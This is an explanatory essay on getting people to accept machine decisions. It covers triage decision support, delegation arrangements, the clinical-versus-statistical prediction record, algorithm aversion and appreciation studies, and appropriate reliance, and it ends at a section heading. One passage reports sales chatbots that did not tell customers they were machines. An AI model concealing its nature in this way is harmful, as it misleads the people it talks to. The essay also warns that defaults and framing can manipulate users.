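# Persuading people to hand decisions to machines: the methods, the ethics, and the roles of cognitive scientists and data scientists

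## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Hospitals, courts, banks, armies and employers use machines to help them decide, and sometimes to decide for them. A machine here is any system that produces a decision or a recommendation, from a formula with two terms to an agent built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Organisations that install these machines often find that their staff ignore or override the output, and they look for ways to change that. Persuasion covers any deliberate attempt to raise acceptance short of force or a direct order, from an honest account of the machine's track record to a screen that requires one click to agree and six to disagree. Cognitive and behavioural scientists, who study how people decide, work on these methods, as do data scientists, who build the machines. A method can get people to accept more of the output without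 getting them to accept the right output.

### One triage desk, four arrangements

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) notes that a nurse, rather than a physician, often makes the first critical decision in an emergency department by assigning, within minutes of a patient's arrival, an urgency level that sets the course of care. The qualitative study *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* puts the time available at three to five minutes, in which the nurse has to combine the patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history.

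*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a system that some US hospitals use in triage. The system takes in the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. It then predicts the probability that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, the probability that they will need emergency surgery, and the probability that they will be admitted. If either of the first two probabilities is high enough, the system recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise, the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level on screen within seconds, with a short explanation in ordinary language, and can enter a different level.

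A supervisor might think the nurses depart from the ranking too often and want them to follow it. This request means different things depending on who has the authority to decide, and there are four ways to assign that authority.

| Arrangement | At the triage desk | How the machine's level comes to stand |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The screen shows level 3 and waits for the nurse to enter a level | The nurse enters level 3 |
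| The machine decides unless vetoed | Level 3 goes on the record after one minute | The nurse does nothing |
| The machine decides within limits | The machine assigns levels 4 and 5 itself and passes all other patients to the nurse | The patient falls inside limits that the hospital set beforehand |
| The machine decides alone | The machine assigns every level and the nurse works through the queue | The hospital switched the system on |

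The US system belongs in the top row. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), two cognitive scientists, call this arrangement "AI-assisted decision-making": the machine supplies predictions or explanations, and a person makes the final decision. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, uses a finer, five-level scale from Simmler and Frischknecht (2021). On that scale a machine offers options, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person vetoes, acts and then informs someone, or acts without informing anyone. The two lowest levels are forms of advice, and at the two highest the machine decides alone. Deciding within limits has no level of its own because the machine's role varies by case. The same machine can act alone on a sprained wrist and only advise on chest pain. A common argument for such limits is that machines should pass complex or ambiguous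 decisions to human experts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) endorse this view for high-stakes fields such as healthcare and aviation in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*.

According to Van Rooy, each arrangement tends to produce different mistakes. A person choosing among options tends to fix on the first one shown or on one that suits an existing belief. A person who only approves may show automation bias, which means favouring an automated suggestion over correct evidence against it. Someone holding a veto may let a bad decision through because harm from doing nothing feels less blameworthy than harm from acting. People who are never consulted lose touch with how the machine works and are unprepared when they have to step in. Van Rooy derived these pairings from imagined policy scenarios and did not measure them, and the article places the pull of the first option at two different levels,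 so the pairings are more useful as a checklist than as findings. Under a veto arrangement, silence counts as agreement, so when a supervisor reports that nurses accepted 95% of the machine's levels, the nurses may simply have been too busy to object.

Research on triage is moving towards machines that could decide alone. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an agent that sorts the readings patients send in from home by urgency. On average, individual human reviewers chose exactly the same category as the agent 62.1% of the time, and the same category as each other 59.7% of the time. The agent put 23 of the 24 readings that a majority of reviewers considered emergencies in the emergency category, along with another 33. It matched the majority on only 45 of the 80 readings they placed in the next category down, urgent. A nurse checking the agent's decisions would spend some minutes on each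 of the 33 extra alarms, whereas an agent acting alone would set off an emergency response for each. The low agreement among reviewers also makes the agent harder to supervise, because a nurse's disagreement with it may be no more than the usual disagreement between colleagues.

### Accepting an answer and delegating before it exists

Accepting a machine's output means letting it stand as the decision. A nurse who sees a recommended level 3, looks at the patient and enters level 3 has accepted an output that the nurse could check against the patient. A hospital that lets the machine assign levels 4 and 5 is delegating, which means giving the machine authority to decide before anyone knows what it will decide. The hospital accepts those outputs in advance, so it can rely only on its general opinion of the machine.

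Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied choices like the hospital's. They gave 240 people thirty problems each: ten sentences to check for grammar, ten one-day trips to plan and ten questions about pictures. For each problem, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, and only then saw the AI's answer beside the correct one. The AI was a script that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Participants' decisions to delegate depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI to be, and those beliefs carried over between tasks. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's accuracy on grammar did not predict its accuracy on pictures.

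The beliefs also moved slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In their version, the belief should change after each answer by

(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ expresses how firmly the person held the starting belief, as if it rested on that many earlier answers. Take someone who starts at 50% with n₀ = 4 and then sees the AI get its first answer right. The change should be (1 − 0.5) / (4 + 1) = 0.1, which brings the belief to 60%. The participants moved about half as far as the rule prescribes, which in this case would leave them at 55%. They had the correct answer in front of them after every problem, too. A triage nurse may wait hours to find out whether a patient needed intensive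 care, or never find out, so beliefs about a hospital's machine could well lag further behind its real accuracy.

Biswas and colleagues also use the word "delegation" for accepting a line of code that an editor has already displayed. It is better to use different words for accepting a machine's suggestion and handing it a decision, because a method that influences one may not influence the other. A clearer explanation of the level 3 on the screen can change what the nurse enters, but it comes too late to affect the decision whether to switch the machine on.

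When people see advice they often go only part of the way towards it, and a count of yes and no misses this. Psychologists use a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the nurse estimates a patient's chance of admission at 40%, the machine estimates 60%, and the nurse settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning the nurse moved halfway to the machine's estimate. A value of 0 means the nurse ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and a negative value means they moved away from it. If the advice equals the nurse's first estimate, the denominator is zero, so the measure is undefined and the case is left out.

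The measure captures reliance, or how far a final decision follows the machine's output. It suits the laboratory better than the ward because it needs a first estimate made before the advice arrives. At the US triage desks, the recommendation appears within seconds, and a log of final levels cannot show what the nurse would have entered without it. The measure also doesn't show who was right. To judge whether reliance was appropriate (following the machine where it is right and departing from it where it is wrong), a researcher needs the outcomes too, such as whether the patient went home that evening or into intensive care.

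### Why anyone wants to persuade

Research comparing human judgement with simple formulas is older than the computer. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 offenders paroled from three of the state's prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their judgements. They were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much less accurate at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only aptitude test scores and high school records. The counsellors had the same information, plus further test results and an interview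 with each student. They did about as well as the equation in predicting women's grades and worse in predicting men's.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In "clinical" prediction, an expert combines the facts in their head; in "statistical" prediction, a fixed rule combines them. The rule did at least as well as the expert in all of Meehl's studies, of which there were about 20, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. By then the count had risen to 136 studies. Grove and Meehl called a study decisive if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that test, 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert. The eight had no obvious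 feature in common, and in most of the 136 the experts had more information than the rule. Experience and years of training made little difference.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the same analysis, found that the rule was about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of counting. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a meta-analytic figure of d = 0.12, a small effect of roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. The summary that formulas "match or beat" experts is accurate, but many of the results are ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to award ties to the formula because it was generally cheaper. That is true of a tally on a sheet of paper but less obvious for a hospital-wide system. Modern decision support takes substantial resources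 to develop and integrate, as Meyer (2024) stresses, and an organisation can justify the expense only if it expects clear benefits.

The record has limits that affect what a supervisor may claim. Grove and Meehl included only studies that reported accuracy as a number, and all of them concerned health or human behaviour. Any statistical rule beyond the simplest needs many past cases of the same kind with known outcomes. Such cases exist for parole, college grades and hospital admissions, but not for a diplomatic crisis with few precedents. Researchers still debate whether formulas outperform human judgement in such hard-to-quantify domains.

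A prediction is also only part of a decision. The US triage system can estimate from data that a patient has a 6% chance of needing intensive care. Whether 6% deserves level 2 depends on a threshold, and somebody had to set it by deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed emergency. Meehl's studies show that rules are good at making predictions, but the studies provide little guidance on choosing thresholds.

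The general record also doesn't show that any particular machine is reliable. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two chatbots, taking physicians' ratings as the correct answer. The nurses matched the physicians for 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. Newer models have since replaced both chatbots, and agreement with physicians doesn't measure what happened to the children. Still, a supervisor who had persuaded those nurses to follow Grok 3 would have raised acceptance of the machine but, by the study's measure, made triage worse.

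Grove and Meehl complained that after 66 years of consistent results from the comparisons, most professionals still relied on their own judgement. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* gives as one reason that many practitioners do not think their decisions are suboptimal, and so see no problem for a formula to solve. Psychologists later used the term "algorithm aversion" for the preference for human judgement over a machine known or shown to be better.

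Many practitioners also object that the dispute is needless, since a sensible person uses both formula and judgement. Grove and Meehl replied that somebody still has to combine the facts about a patient into one prediction, and that "using both" does not settle which prediction to act on when the formula and the expert disagree. When the machine only advises, the nurse always makes that choice, so an organisation that believes the machine is better has to either change the arrangement or persuade the nurse.

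### Teams and tools

Military and medical writers increasingly describe a person, such as a nurse, and a machine as a team. Wang and colleagues define human-agent teaming as collaboration in which people and agents pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities, and keep coordinating and negotiating as they work. They define an agent as a system that can perceive its surroundings, reason and act. They distinguish teaming from "just" using an AI-supported tool, and they excluded studies of tool use from their review, which kept 133 of about 6,000 papers.

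By that definition the US triage system is a tool, because it produces a triage level when the nurse enters a patient and then stops. A machine would come closer to being a team member if it monitored vital signs in the waiting room, moved a deteriorating patient up the queue, prompted the nurse to repeat a doubtful blood pressure reading, and took over minor cases when the department filled up. The boundary is soft, and Wang and colleagues' own search included decision-support systems where the collaboration was close enough. Still, the distinction affects what the nurse has to accept. A nurse using a tool accepts or rejects single outputs, while a nurse in a team with a machine also accepts a division of labour that routinely involves delegation and may change during the shift. Wang and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on how teams divide tasks and learn to coordinate,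 and have paid much less attention to how teams form and how they improve over the long term. So there is little evidence yet on whether a nurse who is willing to go along with a machine in the first week will still be willing in the second year.

### What the two professions bring

A report from the US National Academies lists cognitive science, cultural anthropology, decision science, neuroscience and psychology among the fields that study how people decide, and says that scientists do not fully understand the process. Researchers in these fields have identified some regularities, such as slow belief updating, and developed ways to measure them. Some measures record behaviour, such as weight of advice or the share of problems a person delegates, while others rely on what people report about themselves. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*,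 a survey in nine Shanghai emergency departments, asked nurses who had used an AI triage system for at least three months about their intention to use it. Intention was related to how risky the system seemed and to psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up or make a mistake without punishment. The survey collected answers at a single time, so it cannot establish which of these caused which, and nurses who intend to use the system may still override it in practice.

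Data scientists build the machine and test its output. For triage, they choose the inputs, fit a model to each hospital's records, convert probabilities into triage levels, and generate the explanation on the screen. The US system bases its explanations on Shapley values, a method from game theory that calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and translates them into sentences. Data scientists judge the output by its sensitivity (the share of true emergencies that the machine catches), specificity (the share of non-emergencies that it doesn't flag), and agreement with a human standard. A machine that scores well on all three still has no effect if nobody acts on its output.

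Meyer argues that the behavioural scientist's work should start before the data scientist's is done, because people make decisions at many points in the development and deployment of an algorithm and bring their biases and limitations to those decisions. Setting the triage threshold is one such decision. Meyer therefore sees an essential part for behavioural decision researchers in studying the people who build and install the system, as well as the people who use it.

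Van Rooy (2023), in *Designing the interaction between humans and autonomous systems*, makes a fuller case for bringing behavioural science into design. Van Rooy argues that because an autonomous system acts without continuous human control, the person working beside it needs to understand what it is doing and whether to trust it. Psychologists have long studied this understanding under the names "mental models" and "situation awareness", but their research is hard for designers to turn into a working interface. Van Rooy advises designers to start with behavioural economics, which is more practical and deals directly with decisions under uncertainty.

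Van Rooy takes from that field the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Operators under time pressure fall back on fast thinking, and its errors are fairly predictable. Someone who believes an autonomous vehicle is running well may discount a warning signal. A drone operator may fix on the first altitude the system reports without checking it against another source. Van Rooy proposes three kinds of remedy. The interface can support slow thinking by showing evidence for and against the machine's answer, stating how uncertain the answer is, or withholding it until the person has thought about the problem. Designers can keep the mental load down by cutting needless alerts and adapting the display to signs of fatigue. Training can let operators practise in simulation and teach them about their own biases.

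The paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment, and some of its support comes from distant fields, including property appraisal and fisheries management. Van Rooy also cites 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, in which features that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, meaning that people followed the machine less often when it was wrong. However, users found these features less friendly, and people who already enjoyed hard thinking benefited most. A hospital that chose its interface by asking nurses which one they liked might well choose the one that led them to accept more of the machine's errors.

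The same knowledge can also serve a supervisor who only wants higher numbers. Van Rooy describes how designers already use defaults, framing and the popularity of an option to steer people's choices. In one well-known study, making organ donation the default greatly increased the number of donors. Moving the triage machine from advising to deciding unless vetoed also changes the default, and would probably raise acceptance of its good and bad levels alike. Van Rooy warns of a fine line between gentle persuasion and manipulation, and considers a design manipulative when it exploits people's vulnerabilities or leads users into choices against their own best interests. At a triage desk, the user is the nurse, so this wording leaves out the patient, who bears the result.

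## Why people refuse machine decisions

When nurses override the triage machine, their supervisor sees only the triage levels they entered, not their reasons, and different reasons call for different responses. Accuracy figures may persuade a nurse who has never seen any, but they don't address the objection of a nurse who can tell that the machine is wrong about a particular patient.

### What algorithm aversion means

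Algorithm aversion means preferring a human judgement to a machine's despite knowing, or having seen evidence, that the machine's is better. Suppose a hospital shows its nurses that a machine catches more emergencies than they do. A nurse who understands the figures but would still rather go by a colleague's guess is algorithm-averse. Three other attitudes can lead nurses to override the machine.

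General distrust is a feeling about AI as a whole. In August 2026, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of those who used it every day, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Many people worry about AI and use it anyway, so a hospital can learn little from an attitude survey about how often its nurses will override a machine's decisions.

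Some people may refuse a machine's decisions because they don't know how good it is, such as a nurse who has never seen its record. Sunstein and Gaffe (2025), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, treat a preference for humans without clear evidence of which performs better as a "softer" form of aversion. It is more useful to separate ignorance from aversion, because a person who lacks the evidence isn't disregarding it.

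Refusal can also be justified. The machine may be worse than the nurse, as Grok 3 was on the measure used in the paediatric triage study. Even a machine that is better on average will be wrong about some patients, and the nurse may have reason to think that a particular patient is one of them.

Researchers define algorithm aversion in different ways. One definition in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, from Commerford and colleagues (2019), is discounting a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a person. People can do this even when the computer is no better than the person, so an experiment may find aversion by one definition and none by another.

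### Dropping the better forecaster

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played an MBA admissions officer. They received facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each one's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

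The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the results. A third group saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

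In *An example data analysis*, Collins counted the choices in the original data again. Of the people who had skipped the practice, 59 of 91 chose the model, as did 57 of the 90 who had seen only their own forecasts. Among people who had watched the model at work, 23 of 90 chose it, as did 21 of the 90 who had also seen their own forecasts. Seeing the model perform cut its share from about 64% to 24%. Choosing their own forecasts also cost participants money, since the model's would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own earned $1.38.

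Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model's forecasts and the human's saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, they were also less likely to choose it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

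Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the result to people losing confidence more readily in a model than in a human after seeing them make errors. Watching the model forecast lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies, while watching a human forecast lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human's errors were larger. Most people who said they were equally confident in both bet on the human.

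During practice in the admissions task, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and participants missed by 27. Someone who put every applicant at the 50th percentile would miss by about 25, if the applicants were spread evenly. Participants who lost confidence in the model were therefore right that it was a poor forecaster, but they failed to recognize that they were poor forecasters too.

A later study in the series asked 1,036 people online to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model had a much bigger lead over participants than in the admissions study, with an average error about half theirs. According to the counts in *Reproducing the original findings*, 57% of the people who had not seen the model perform chose it (302 of 528), compared with 43% of those who had (217 of 508). This fall was far smaller than the 40-point fall in the admissions study.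 The two studies also differed in their participants, payment and length of practice, so the model's bigger lead may not be the reason. Either way, the result of the admissions study can't be assumed to hold for other machines.

### Giving the machine's advice more weight

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave everyone identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164) and then estimated again. The average weight of advice, meaning the fraction of the distance people moved from their first estimate toward the advice, was 0.45 for those who believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those who believed it came from other participants. The gap was similar for forecasts of a song's place in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and of how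 attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26).

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice, but people gave more weight to the algorithm's, an effect called algorithm appreciation. People who show this effect can still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. They would have done best to adopt the advice outright, but they gave it an average weight of only 0.34.

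People favoured the machine less when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 studies and asked 403 people to choose which estimate should determine their bonus, before anyone had seen any results. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves.

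Professional experience also weakened the preference for algorithmic advice. The last experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in US national security, most of whom worked for the government. Both groups estimated a man's weight and gave probabilities for three events, including the United Kingdom formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public again relied more on advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on the advice under either label, and when it carried the algorithm label, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

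The professionals ignored advice from people as well as from machines, so "aversion" is the wrong word for what they did. The evidence that ignoring the advice made them less accurate is thin. It rests on three events, and the advice was badly off for one of them. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline.

### How the two sets of results fit together

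Side by side, the choices in the two papers agree better than their titles do.

| Task | Alternative to the machine | Had people seen the machine's errors? | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA applicants, 2015 | Own forecasts | No | 64% |
| MBA applicants, 2015 | Own forecasts | Yes | 24% |
| Airline passengers, 2015 | Own forecast | No | 57% |
| Airline passengers, 2015 | Own forecast | Yes | 43% |
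| Airline passengers, 2019 | Own forecast | No | 66% |
| Airline passengers, 2019 | Another participant's forecast | No | 88% |

In both papers, most people chose the machine when they had not seen it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally distrust machines, when it was about how people respond after seeing a machine err.

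People's willingness to use a machine also depends on whose judgement it would replace. People tend to overrate their own judgement, so a machine they consider much better than a stranger may seem only slightly better than themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they compared their studies, as participants bet on the model more readily against another person than against themselves. They suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the machine could replace.

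A hospital should expect its triage nurses to resist a machine's decisions more than members of the public guessing a stranger's weight, because the machine competes with the nurses' own judgement, they see its errors over months of shifts, and they have years of experience. The 2015 results suggest that the hospital could raise acceptance by hiding the machine's errors, but the nurses would then be unable to notice if the machine got worse.

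### What people believe about machines

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found one explanation for the asymmetry in how people treat errors. In seven studies, consumers tended to assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. Telling them about an algorithm's ability to learn offered a way to reduce the aversion. Participants in the 2015 studies held a similar view, rating learning from mistakes between 3.7 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Reich and colleagues call the assumption often faulty, but it is correct for a fixed formula, which will repeat its error on the next identical case. Whether a nurse is right to assume this about the hospital's machine depends on whether anyone updates it.

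People probably refuse machine decisions partly because they expect too much of the machine. Before seeing any forecasts, people in the large airline study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Few forecasters could meet such expectations, so an organisation that oversells its machine is likely to disappoint its staff.

Castelo and colleagues (2019) argued that people resist algorithms more when a task seems to call for intuition or taste. In *We and It*, a review of 118 studies, Chugunova and Sele (2020) similarly conclude that people accept machines for tasks they see as analytical but are reluctant to accept them for social ones. They describe a field experiment in which chatbots made sales calls for financial services. When customers did not know they were talking to a machine, the chatbots made sales about as often as experienced staff.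 Telling customers at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80%. Customers who knew said the chatbot was less knowledgeable and empathetic, but the call data showed no difference in its performance.

People in the 2019 experiments gave more weight to the algorithm even when forecasting romantic attraction, a very subjective topic. This is probably because they were predicting someone else's reaction, which has a right answer. In the earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people who wanted recommendations to suit their own taste in books, films or jokes relied on friends over recommender systems. Beliefs about an algorithm's performance also matter. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, cite Castelo's finding that willingness to rely on an algorithm depends more on how effective people think it is than on how uneasy it makes them.

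**The belief that one's own case is unique.** Longoni and colleagues (2019) proposed that patients resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is special about them. Ratings from the 2015 studies fit this idea and suggest that the concern is stronger when the cases are people. Participants rated whether a human or a formula was better at treating each case individually. They favoured the human when the cases were MBA students (3.5 to 3.6 on the five-point scale) and rated the two about equal when the cases were US states (2.9).

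In an experiment by Promberger and Baron (2006), people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. They were not necessarily wrong, since they had not been told that the computer was as good as the doctor. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) replied to Longoni and colleagues that patients prefer AI if it is better than the human provider. On that view, patients fear being treated as an average case, but enough accuracy can outweigh that fear.

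**Moral decisions.** Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people object to machines making moral decisions. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) attributes the objection to a perception that machines are "mindless". Protte and Mir Djawadi report that it can persist in medicine, criminal justice and the military even when the machine decides as a human would and the outcome is good. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) quotes an abstract that describes strong aversion to algorithmic recommendations in military scenarios, especially those with high collateral damage.

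Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) studied why people object. According to Chicago Booth's summary, 700 people read about a health insurer that planned to let an algorithm make certain decisions about customers' plans. The more morally relevant they found those decisions, the more they intended to switch insurer. Another study suggested that people believe algorithms consider only outcomes, whereas a person would also consider fairness and honesty and judge each case separately. Participants also disliked human decision-makers who simply maximised benefits over costs, but trusted them more than algorithms.

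These are stated intentions about an imaginary insurer, and people who say they would switch often stay. The objection itself is harder to dismiss than a doubt about the machine's forecasts, because more evidence of accuracy would not settle it. A nurse, for example, can accept the machine's estimate of a patient's risk and still dispute the threshold the hospital set.

### When refusal makes sense

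The 2015 participants had the same facts about each applicant as the model, and participants in the 2019 airline experiment were told that the model had no extra information. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed one of the best reasons for refusing a machine, which is that the person has information the machine lacks. For example, a nurse who sees that a patient with normal vital signs is grey and cannot finish a sentence has information that may be missing from the triage system's inputs.

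In the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, extra information seldom helped the experts beat the formula, which limits this defence. A nurse's private information can justify overriding the machine for the grey patient, but not overriding it routinely. A hospital can check whether overrides are justified by seeing whether those patients turned out closer to the nurse's level or the machine's.

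People sometimes refuse a machine's decision out of self-interest. A nurse who would be blamed for following a wrong recommendation has a reason to refuse it, however accurate the machine is on average. People may also value control for its own sake. In three experiments with 841 people, on financial and romantic decisions, Schaap and Bosse found little sign of a default aversion to algorithms. Participants traded control against benefits and weighed the two differently in the two settings. This fits the finding in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who accepts a lower return to keep control of their savings has made a reasonable trade. The same preference is harder to defend in a triage nurse, because the patient bears the consequences.

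People may also keep refusing machine decisions because refusing prevents them from seeing the evidence that would change their minds. Two management scientists, de Véricourt and Gurkan, built a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* illustrates it with a doctor who must decide whether to perform a biopsy. If the doctor follows the machine's recommendation to perform one and the result proves the machine right, the doctor trusts it more. If the doctor overrides the recommendation and does no biopsy, the doctor doesn't find out whether the machine was right.

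Suppose that 80% of a machine's warnings are right, and that a doctor will order a biopsy on a warning only if they believe that at least half are. A doctor who initially believes that 60% are right orders the biopsies, sees the results and revises that estimate towards 80%. If the doctor instead starts at 40%, they override every warning, see no results and have no reason to change their estimate. Neither doctor dislikes machines, and both follow the same rule, but they act differently because they started with different beliefs. Confidence figures from the machine's maker might change the second doctor's mind, as might a hospital policy of following up some of the overridden cases.

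De Véricourt and Gurkan's theoretical result shows how doctors could get stuck this way, but it does not measure how often they do. It also cannot explain the 2015 experiments, where people saw the result of every practice forecast, including the model's. The case for calling people irrational is strongest for the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, because they had the same information as the model, full feedback, nobody to blame them and money at stake. Hospital staff seldom work under those conditions, so the laboratory rates are a poor guide to what share of overrides on a ward is irrational.

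### Language models and the West Point experiment

The field's defining experiments used statistical models that returned a number. People may treat a language model differently, since it can give advice in fluent sentences and many people use one every day. The recent evidence does not point to a uniform aversion. Zhang and Gosline (2023), who studied persuasive writing by generative AI and by human experts, described the bias they found as favouritism towards humans rather than aversion to AI. This distinction matters in practice because people who favour human work can still judge a machine's work fairly. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economics experiments from 2020 to 2026, concludes that neither aversion nor appreciation describes people well. People may underuse good systems because they find them opaque, want to keep their autonomy or distrust the institution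 behind them. They may also rely too much on poor systems.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested both errors in one experiment, using an image-identification aid rather than a language model. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

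The cadets were less prone to overreliance. When the AI was wrong on the easier aircraft, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8% of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and accuracy in practice. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference in the comparable public sample. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain this but do not claim to have proved it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

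Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from overreliance does not make them readier to take good advice. The rejection rates probably overstate refusal, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Each cadet judged five easier aircraft, and about 44% of trials came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 easier trials with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include almost all of them. They also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

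Comparing the AI with the human analyst is a better test because only the label differs. Both groups switched slightly more often for the AI, but neither difference was significant. By Commerford's definition, the experiment found no algorithm aversion. A hospital that wants to count refusals can avoid the overcounting in the West Point analysis by looking only at patients for whom the nurse's first level differed from the machine's.

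## When accepting the machine is the right choice

A supervisor who wants nurses to accept more of the machine's triage levels needs to know which levels they should accept. The usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means avoiding both overreliance (following the machine when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right). Researchers can apply these definitions once the outcomes are known, but nurses have to decide beforehand, so they need a rule that doesn't depend on knowing the outcome.

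### A rule for the person at the desk

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that people should rely on whichever party is more likely to be correct, rather than judging each decision to rely on an answer by whether that answer proves correct. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, the machine predicts that both will repay, and only one does. Judged by outcome, accepting one prediction was appropriate and accepting the other was not, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Or suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the machine 99.999%. If the person is unsure, accepting the machine's answer is the right choice, even on the rare occasion when that answer is wrong.

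How the rule applies depends on what the person knows about the case at hand. Someone who knows only the two track records will side with the same party every time, and so can never do better than that party alone. Knowing details of the case can help them do better. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who normally leave exposure to the camera but override it in snow, where they know it errs. The machine's answer can also be useful evidence. If a triage machine rarely raises false alarms but misses some emergencies, a nurse can readily accept its urgent ratings and look harder at the patients it ranks low.

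"More likely to be right" also treats all errors as equally bad, but in triage they are not. If missing an emergency does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a nurse should act on a warning whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 1 in 11, even if the warning is probably false. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores decisions by their payoffs. The examples below count every error the same to keep the arithmetic simple.

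One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A nurse shows automation bias by entering the machine's triage level of 4 despite seeing that the patient is grey and breathless. Accepting the level 4 is not automation bias if the machine has a good record and nothing about the patient contradicts it, even if the patient later collapses.

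### One hundred cases

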